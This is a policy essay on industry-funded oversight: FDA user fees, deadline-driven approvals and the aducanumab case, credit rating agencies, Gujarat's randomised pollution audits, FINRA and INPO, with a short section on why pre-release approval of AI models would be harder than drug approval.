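Industry fees paid about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. By the early 2020s, industry fees, including those for generic drugs, covered about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen told POGO, a watchdog organisation, that the system had "tilted the agency" towards industry. David Kessler, the commissioner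 who helped set up the fees, thought the FDA was stronger "on balance" but warned that "subtle biases" could creep in.

The fees sped up drug approval. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the law. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that every 100 additional FDA staff shortened a review by 3.3 months. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source. If so, Congress could have achieved much the same speed with taxes and avoided the bargain struck every five years.

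Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* reports that in August 2026 the FDA published a proposed agreement to renew that bargain for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, and that the current law expires on 30 September 2027. According to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, it is the first agreement in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before, with less hiring. *Graham*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a public meeting at which FDA officials tied the agreement to the administration's priorities.

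The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) urges Congress to pass the agreement early and welcomes two new meetings at which companies and the FDA can resolve factory problems. It puts the median approval time at 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones. Those are also the effective deadlines for new drugs, so the agency seems to use nearly all the time it has. The Chamber complains that the FDA rejects too many applications that it later approves. These rejections may be inefficient, but they show that the FDA still refuses applications from companies that pay the fees.

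### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In March 2008 a New England Journal of Medicine study by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn suggested that the deadlines had made drugs less safe. Among drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14 per cent later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, told CTV News that the FDA "won't approve a drug if we are not ready".

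Carpenter admitted to omitting "four or five" boxed warnings but said the FDA's records also had gaps. The corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in July, covered drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Safety problems had affected 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of the other 226. The difference remained, but it rested on about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably. Only 28 per cent of approvals in the corrected data came near a deadline, whereas Throckmorton had spoken of a vast majority, so the two sides were evidently counting differently.

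In a larger study in 2012, Carpenter and colleagues examined the timing of approval for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had dropped to a twelfth of its peak. Approvals did not bunch in this way before the deadlines existed. The researchers also examined the later history of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, the company's experience and other factors. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

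Reviewers may need all the available time for difficult drugs, which would also be the most likely to cause safety problems later. Carpenter's group tried to account for this by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same point in a review before 1992, and got similar results. In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they called clear errors in the data, added other possible explanations and found a relationship that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". They had an interest in defending their employer, as Carpenter had in defending his earlier work. It is well established that decisions bunch near deadlines. Harm to safety is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on disputed coding of a small number of drugs.

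*Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) is more reassuring. It compared drugs from before and after 1992 and found no statistically significant change in the proportion withdrawn for safety reasons, which was 2 to 3 per cent in both periods. But that is only 13 to 20 of the 662 drugs in the data, too few to rule out a moderate increase. The withdrawal rate also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. A stable average does not contradict Carpenter's finding either, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, who may have improved the decisions that nobody had to rush.

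Faster approval also benefits patients. Philipson and colleagues estimated how much later each of 284 drugs would have arrived without the law, and used sales to value the time saved. They estimated the total gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Companies received about $11 billion to $13 billion of that gain. They estimated that the law caused a loss of at most 56,000 years of life, assuming that it was to blame for every new drug withdrawn after 1992 and that those drugs had no benefit.

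The gain in life-years is a sum of money, including the industry's profits, divided by the value of a year of life, rather than a count of patients saved. The published range is based on a value of $100,000 a year. At $300,000, the highest value the paper cites, the same money would equal only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the lower figure barely exceeds the estimated loss. The calculation also counts sales as a benefit even if a drug does little for those who take it. One of the four authors worked at the drug company Biogen Idec and another at an investment firm, and Philipson had advised the FDA's commissioner. The estimate is still reasonable evidence that the gains from speed outweighed the losses, but the margin is too uncertain to quote with confidence.

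### Where reviewers go next

The revolving door between the FDA and drug companies may also give the industry influence. Two doctors, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, traced 55 FDA reviewers who had worked on approvals of cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. By early 2016, 26 had left the agency, and 15 of those had gone on to work or consult for drug companies (KFF Health News, *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*). The true number may be higher, because Bien and Prasad could not find out where eight of the reviewers worked (Mezher, 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*).

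The study counted reviewers' later jobs but did not examine their decisions, so it cannot show that those who joined the industry had been more lenient. Prasad raised the possibility, but Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, replied that too many people check each decision for one reviewer to do much damage, and that former officials help companies prepare better applications. A proper test would compare the approvals and rejections of reviewers who left for industry with those of colleagues who stayed. Bien and Prasad could not attempt this because the FDA kept its rejections secret. In 2025 the agency began publishing its rejection letters, which may make such a study easier.

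### Aducanumab

The FDA's approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, in June 2021 is the best-documented recent case of the agency working too closely with a company. Biogen had stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019 because an independent committee concluded they were unlikely to succeed. When the company analysed the complete data, one trial seemed to show a small benefit at the highest dose and the other showed none. Two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research discussed the findings at a conference with Billy Dunn, director of the FDA's neuroscience office.

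The agency and the company then formed a working group. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive e-mail exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, including at least 40 meetings of the group. The full number is unknown because the FDA had no clear record of its informal contacts. FDA files showed only 13 meetings, according to *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals* in Becker's Hospital Review.

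In November 2020 the FDA consulted a committee of outside experts about the drug. The agency and Biogen had written the briefing document together, and FDA staff had asked the company to move a paragraph, drafted by the agency, into Biogen's section. The document gave too little space to FDA statisticians who doubted the results. Even so, ten of the eleven experts voted against treating the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain.

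In April 2021 an internal FDA council also reacted badly to ordinary approval. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It accepted aducanumab's reduction of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, as such an endpoint. Officials had considered ordinary approval for nine months. They spent three weeks on accelerated approval and approved the drug on 7 June, their deadline. The label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, though Biogen had tested the drug only in people at an early stage. The company priced it at $56,000 a year and thought annual sales might peak at $18 billion.

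The FDA's defenders have a case. Patients had no treatment for the underlying disease, and many wanted the chance to try one. Helping a company interpret messy data may also rescue a useful drug. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, later slowed the disease modestly in a large trial, which gives the surrogate endpoint some support. The agency maintained that its officials had acted appropriately, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). But the FDA's internal review said that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document had been a mistake. Democratic staff wrote the congressional report, which relies heavily on this review and on the companies' and agency's documents.

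The 1962 law requires substantial evidence that a drug works, and the approval was at least a departure from that standard in the company's favour. Biogen also worked hard to win approval. Investigators found no bribe, and the FDA's own officials encouraged much of the contact, so cultural capture fits the record better than bought influence. Working with a company on the same data for a year would tend to make its hopes look reasonable to officials. The deadline may explain the hurried switch in the last weeks, but it does not explain the approval itself, because the FDA could also have met the deadline by refusing the drug.

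After approval, the drug sold less than Biogen had expected because Medicare, the government health insurance scheme for older Americans, offered only limited coverage. Biogen took the drug off the market in January 2024, as AJMC (2025) reported. The FDA never ordered the withdrawal, which resulted from Medicare's limits on coverage.

The inspector general of the health department, which oversees the FDA, has since looked for similar cases. Its January 2025 report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, examined 24 of the 278 drugs that had received accelerated approval by the end of 2021 and identified concerns about three, including aducanumab. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* presented this as a sign that aducanumab was generally an outlier. That seems fair, especially as the inspectors had picked ten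 of the 24 because people had already raised concerns about them. The FDA accepted a recommendation to keep better records of meetings, which the inspector general marked as implemented in May 2026. The FDA rejected another recommendation, to define when its council on accelerated approval must give advice.

### How far the industry's money reaches

Congress has passed the fee law seven times, so it is hard to call faster review a departure from what elected majorities wanted. The companies have clearly shaped the terms, and some drugs may have reached patients with too little scrutiny as a result, but that would be weak capture at most. Fees and deadlines can influence a strong regulator, yet the FDA still refuses applications, and every company still runs expensive trials because it expects a refusal without them. The fee itself gives an applicant little leverage, because a company pays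 whether or not its drug is approved and cannot take its money to a more lenient examiner, as a bond issuer can with rating agencies.

Political pressure on the agency has lately become more visible than pressure from the industry. In 2025 the administration cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it had spared drug reviewers. That June the agency announced vouchers for products that serve national priorities, promising a decision within one or two months. Some went to companies that had agreed with the White House to lower their prices. A company's willingness to cut prices, though it benefits the public, is not evidence that its drug is safe enough to review six times faster.

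### Why an AI model is harder to approve

Several writers have proposed an FDA for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for "earnest consideration" of requiring approval before frontier models are released, but lists steps that governments should take first. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that a simple copy of the FDA would suit AI. They pointed to the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about its potential harms.

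The greatest obstacle is that AI has no equivalent of the phase 3 trial. A drug is a fixed substance given to a defined group of patients for a stated purpose, so a trial can measure whether those patients do better than others. A frontier model has millions of uses, its developer keeps changing it, and the worst harms may come from a few users who set out to cause them. Nobody can run a randomized trial of a model's effects on the whole world. Nearly all AI testing therefore relies on what medicine calls surrogate endpoints, such as a score on chemistry questions or success in breaking into a practice network, and there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of harm from these. The aducanumab case shows that surrogate endpoints leave a lot of room for argument even in a field with decades of experience. A regulator that cannot say what evidence would be enough will find it hard to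 defend a refusal.

A 12-month review is short compared with the years a company spends developing a drug, but several newer AI models may appear while an examiner studies one. Such a long review of each model might therefore be impractical. An agency could instead approve a developer's safeguards and testing methods and check individual models more quickly.

The timing of the FDA's control would transfer more easily to AI. It begins before the first human trial, years before any sale, and a company may not give an experimental drug to its own staff simply because they work there. The American AI review has no comparable rule for internal deployment.

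## When the examined firm pays the examiner: credit ratings, pollution audits and brokerage

Unlike a drug maker, a company that issues bonds can choose its examiner, and in much of the world a factory chooses its pollution auditor. American stockbrokers also pay for their own supervision, but they cannot choose their supervisor because the law provides only one. All these examiners are private, and economists have checked many of their judgments against later defaults, repeated measurements or public records.

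### How issuers came to pay for ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the highest grade. John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909 and sold the results to investors in printed manuals. Investors remained the customers for about 60 years, until Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970. Its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), followed in 1974. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let investors share the manuals without paying, and that the collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made investors nervous about unrated debt, so issuers became more willing to pay for a rating.

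By then ratings also had legal force. In 1936 bank regulators had barred American banks from buying speculative bonds and told them to use the rating manuals to identify them. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, but counted only ratings from agencies it recognised, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other financial regulators relied on the same list, and the SEC added few names to it over the next 25 years. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the agencies were really selling a "regulatory license". A high grade let an issuer sell to banks and funds that could not otherwise have bought the bond, whether or not anyone believed the grade.

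The recognised agencies benefited from a rule that kept out newcomers, but that alone does not prove entry-barrier capture. The SEC had a plausible public reason for keeping a list of recognised agencies, since brokers could otherwise have bought inflated ratings from any firm willing to sell them.

Issuers could still shop among the agencies on the list. A bank preparing a new security could show its plans to several of them, learn roughly what grade each would give, and hire the most generous, while the others earned little or nothing. Shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each make an independent estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. All three will be too low one time in eight, so a bank that always hires the most favourable agency will get a rating that is too high seven times in eight. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and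 Laura Veldkamp, who modelled this in 2009, pointed out that the problem is worse for more complex securities, because honest estimates of them differ more.

The agencies' staff also had reasons to give generous ratings. At Moody's, managing directors' evaluations depended on the agency's share of the deals in their market, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Financial Crisis Committee Grills Moody's on Ratings Failures* (2010). Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a team there, testified that they "could not turn a deal down".

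### The mortgage ratings

The securities that ruined the agencies' reputation were bundles of home loans. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche took the first losses and the top tranche took the last, so the top tranche could be fairly safe even when the loans were risky, as long as not too many borrowers defaulted at once. The bank wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accepted the lowest interest on it. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeated the process with a pool of existing tranches, often the riskier ones.

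Rating these products was very profitable. The three leading agencies doubled their combined annual revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex securities, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Phil Angelides, who chaired the inquiry that Congress set up into the crisis, told a hearing that Moody's awarded AAA to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, or more than 30 every working day (*Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides*, 2010). Only four American corporations held that grade when he spoke. He said the mortgage securities were worth $869 billion and that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

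The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in its final report that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". It blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, the pursuit of market share, a lack of resources despite record profits, and the absence of meaningful public oversight.

Many investors in the downgraded securities still got most of their money back. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig examined mortgage securities issued without the backing of the government-sponsored housing agencies. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* reports their finding that total losses up to the end of 2013 came to about 6.5 per cent of the securities' pre-crisis value, and that AAA securities made from subprime loans did comparatively well. The ratings therefore look less absurd than the 83 per cent figure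 suggests. But AAA is supposed to mean almost no risk, and CDOs, which these figures leave out, did much worse.

### A shared mistake or a biased one

The agencies' main defence was that they, like nearly everyone else, had not expected house prices to fall across the whole country. Weill (2010), who had led the team that monitored mortgage securities at Moody's, told the commission in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* that the agency had believed in early 2007 that the securities it rated had sufficient protection. Bankers, regulators and the chairman of the Federal Reserve also said that they could not have foreseen the fall. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch lost heavily on billions of dollars' worth of highly rated mortgage securities, which they would hardly have kept if they had known the ratings were worthless. These losses are weaker evidence for the agencies' defence than they seem, because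 the banks had partly relied on the ratings.

Angelides replied that house prices had risen 89 per cent in six years and that even a sister company of Moody's had warned in 2006 of an overheated market. When Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007, prices had fallen only about 4 per cent from their peak. That suggests Moody's made a larger error than failing to predict a crash, though it may have been allowing for further falls.

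A shared forecasting error should affect ratings in much the same way whoever pays for them. To test whether payment mattered, researchers have compared ratings of similar or identical securities when the rater's interests differed. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied the years when Moody's charged issuers but S&P still charged investors. S&P gave lower grades than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose and the gap disappeared. The rise occurred only for bonds that promised higher fees or came from weaker borrowers, where the conflict of interest was greatest. That pattern would be harder to explain if S&P had simply decided that it had been too strict. The study compared the level of the grades, however, so it doesn't show which agency had been more accurate.

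The evidence on CDOs does bear on the accuracy of ratings. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data on 916 CDOs and calculated how large an AAA tranche a leading agency's main model would have allowed. The agency often allowed a larger one. The adjustment was biggest where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, and the usual reasons for departing from a model did not explain it. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades, whereas they should have held up at least as well as the others if analysts had been correcting the model with better information.

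Griffin and Tang's earlier paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), found a difference within one agency that is even harder to reconcile with a shared mistake. The ratings division, which brought in new business, made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored securities after their sale. Neither the time between their reports nor the market's collapse in 2007 accounted for the difference. If the ratings division had followed the surveillance department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test.

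Competition, the remedy that American politicians and regulators had long favoured, may have made matters worse, though the evidence is unsettled. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two leaders gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less useful for predicting default. We would expect this if customers were shopping for leniency. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. When Kee-Hong Bae and two colleagues allowed for such differences in 2015, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

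A shared failure to foresee the housing crash probably explains much of the scale of the disaster, but it does not explain why the errors that researchers can isolate so often favoured the paying customer. In 2010 the Senate voted for a plan to have a public board assign a rating agency to each new complex security. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. The act also required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, which reduced the agencies' legal importance, but issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

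### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, a state in western India, tried something close to the Senate's plan, with pollution auditors in place of rating agencies. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit to the state pollution board. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits.

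The rules already contained most of the usual safeguards. Auditors had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certificates every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report. Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Some plants could buy an audit for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

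*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the board. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose about half at random for a new kind of audit and left the rest under the old rules.

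| | Old audits | New audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose, and could look elsewhere next year | The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it |
| Payment | The plant paid about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit |
| Repeat checks | Almost none | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks |
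| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

Each part addressed a problem that another would have left unsolved. A plant cannot threaten to replace an auditor it didn't choose, but it could still offer a bribe, and repeat checks make it riskier for the auditor to sign a bribed report. With checks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to be known for leniency, since that would win them customers. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory work might have invented the numbers.

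The researchers checked the old audits by sending the same engineering colleges to a sample of plants still audited under the old system. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where few of the colleges' readings fell. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspicious. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of the old audits' readings falsely showed compliance.

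The new audits reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have, so some cheating continued. Six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with the new audits than at the comparison plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. A few plants with extremely high readings in the comparison group also enlarged the estimate, which fell to about 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

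Because plants were chosen at random to receive the package, the experiment can show that the package as a whole worked. It cannot separate the effects of the random assignment of auditors, the central pool and the repeat checks, which all began together. The bonus for accuracy began a year later, so its effect can be partly separated from the rest. Reported pollution in the new audits jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began, with no such jump in the old ones. This is good evidence that the bonus helped, but it is weaker than a randomised comparison, since something else could have changed for those plants at the same time.

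Duflo and colleagues could be more confident that the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This finding matters for any scheme that relies mainly on accreditation, because Gujarat's auditors were accredited all along.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if it had gone on longer. It was cheap, at around $1,300 per plant. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300, though that depends on uncertain estimates of how much harm pollution does.

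### FINRA's structure

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit company that sets and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, removes the firm's choice of examiner in another way. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. It supervises more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 of their representatives. FINRA was formed in 2007 from two older bodies, but the system dates from a 1938 law that let the industry police itself under the SEC's oversight.

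Member firms fund FINRA through fees that depend mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA also collects fines, but its published policy is to spend them only on special projects, which gives staff less reason to fine firms to support the budget. A broker cannot take its fees to a more lenient regulator, but the industry as a whole can still seek influence through FINRA's board. The board normally has 22 members: ten from the industry, eleven who represent the public, and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry members.

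FINRA's powers go well beyond those of most private examiners. It can demand records and testimony, fine or suspend members, expel firms and bar individuals from the industry. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public, since membership is compulsory. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and inspects its work. It also hears appeals against FINRA's punishments, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court.

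These powers still have limits. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had no authority to inspect. In its own 2009 review, FINRA cited this limit but admitted that its examiners had come across facts worth pursuing.

### FINRA's record

The best evidence on FINRA's record comes from BrokerCheck, its public database of brokers' careers, complaints and punishments. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used such records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* to follow the whole American industry. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and the share was more than 15 per cent at some of the largest firms. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders.

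About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, so employers do punish it. But *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016), an earlier draft, found that 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs got new ones in financial services. If the other half kept theirs, about 72 per cent of offenders stayed in the industry or returned to it. The draft also found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

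A record of misconduct can include a complaint that a firm settled because fighting it would have cost more, so the 7 per cent figure does not measure proven offences. FINRA deserves credit for publishing the data. But anyone could have used the data to predict who was likely to offend, and for years FINRA largely left employers and customers to act on it. Many customers never looked, and PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* suggested that unsophisticated investors do not know the information exists. Since 2022 FINRA has been able to require firms with unusually many past offenders to set money aside or accept other restrictions.

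Advisers could also have complaints removed from the database, a process known as expungement, by asking an arbitration panel to recommend the removal and then a court to confirm it. FINRA intended this for claims that were false or mistaken, or that named the wrong person. But the panel often heard only the adviser's side, because a customer who had already settled had no reason to object. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied more than 6,000 requests made between 2007 and 2016 and found that advisers who had won an expungement were more than three times as likely as the average adviser to face new findings of misconduct. That is lower than the fivefold figure for past offenders in general, so the panels may have had some success picking out weak complaints, but they still deleted information that would have helped customers.

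In 2023 the SEC approved stricter rules. Three specially qualified arbitrators must now agree unanimously to a removal, and state regulators may attend the hearing to argue against it. The arbitrators are chosen at random, so the broker, like the audited firms in Gujarat, no longer has any say in who decides.

This record is hard to describe as strong capture, since FINRA expels firms and bars people every year. Its long tolerance of one-sided expungement hearings looks more like weak capture, because it favoured brokers at their customers' expense. But FINRA's arbitration system had also followed the ordinary legal practice of hearing whoever turned up, and proving capture would require evidence that brokers worked to keep the hearings one-sided.

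### Alpine Securities and the limits of private power

In March 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small broker in Utah, for misusing customers' money and charging unfair fees, including a $5,000 monthly account fee. The firm appealed within FINRA and stayed in business under an order to stop the misconduct. A year later, FINRA accused it of violating that order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track procedure under which the expulsion would take effect before the SEC had reviewed it.

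Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution does not allow a private company to hold such power. American courts have long let private bodies help an agency carry out a law, provided the agency keeps control. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably succeed in its challenge to the fast-track expulsion, because expulsion could put a firm out of business before any government official had reviewed the case. The court let FINRA continue its proceedings but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

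The court ruled only on a preliminary request and left most of FINRA's powers intact. It did not decide Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's officials exercise government power and must therefore be appointed and removable as the Constitution requires of government officers. Self-regulation is difficult to defend against both of Alpine's arguments at once, because the SEC must supervise FINRA's punishments more closely the more private FINRA is, while a board that the president does not appoint becomes harder to justify the more FINRA resembles a government agency.

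In another case that June, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decisions. An industry-funded regulator can therefore probably survive a legal challenge if an agency supervises it and has the staff to review its work. Even if the industry paid for much of the routine work, as in the proposal to copy FINRA for AI, the government would still need its own experts. Review also takes time, and a dishonest broker can keep dealing with customers in the meantime.

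### When private examiners report accurately

Changing who pays is not enough. Investors who already own a bond want it to keep a high grade, and an agency that depends on their subscriptions may oblige them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research that found signs of this bias, though less where the rated company had more sophisticated investors, presumably because they were better able to notice a bad rating. Auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, were paid from a central pool with no stake in their findings, and their fixed fee, or later their bonus for accuracy, did not depend on whether the plant was clean or dirty.

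The examined firm must also be unable to dismiss its examiner, a protection that most private testers of AI models lack. Long relationships are risky too. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Rotating auditors was not enough in Gujarat's old system, however, because the plant also chose the next auditor. Very short terms are also a problem because an examiner may need a year to understand a complicated company, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer in such cases.

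Defenders of issuer payment have usually argued that reputation keeps examiners honest. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a comparison of issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings, sets out their argument that no single fee could be worth losing investors' trust. But reputation works only if people discover errors reasonably soon and blame the right firm. A rating may take years to fail, and in 2007 so many failed together that each agency could point to the others. In Gujarat, the colleges could repeat a measurement at the same chimney, typically within ten days. A second team could also repeat a sample of the tests on an AI model, if the developer kept the tested version available. But nobody could soon check a forecast that the model will not contribute to a rare disaster.

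Accurate reports improve a firm's conduct only if someone acts on them. Gujarat's pollution board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of its responses to plants with readings more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of its responses to plants less than 50 per cent over it. The worst polluters cut their pollution when their auditors began reporting accurately. Plants slightly over the limit had much less to fear, and the proportion of readings within the limit barely rose.

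## Voluntary safety programmes in nuclear power and chemicals

In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate once factories could no longer choose them. The American nuclear power and chemical industries relied instead on companies policing one another. The nuclear utilities founded their programme in December 1979, after a partial meltdown that March at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The chemical industry created its programme in response to a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Most outsiders who have studied the nuclear programme think it made plants safer. In the chemical programme's early years, its members cut pollution no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly.

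### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" as well as obeying strict federal rules. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit company in Atlanta. Membership is voluntary, unlike a stockbroker's membership of FINRA, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The utilities pay for INPO and their chief executives fill most of the seats on its board, so on paper it is less independent than a credit rating agency.

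The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked in 2010. INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and training. INPO matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies often cannot afford to do, so its inspectors could know as much as the people they inspected.

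INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives privately and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1. In 2010 about 40 per cent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or a 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

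These meetings make chief executives pay attention to individual plants. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors in Michigan, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

A bad grade also costs a plant money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the industry owns, can see the grades and charges lower premiums to plants with good ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight. None has tried, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did. INPO can also suspend a member, but its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says INPO has never needed to.

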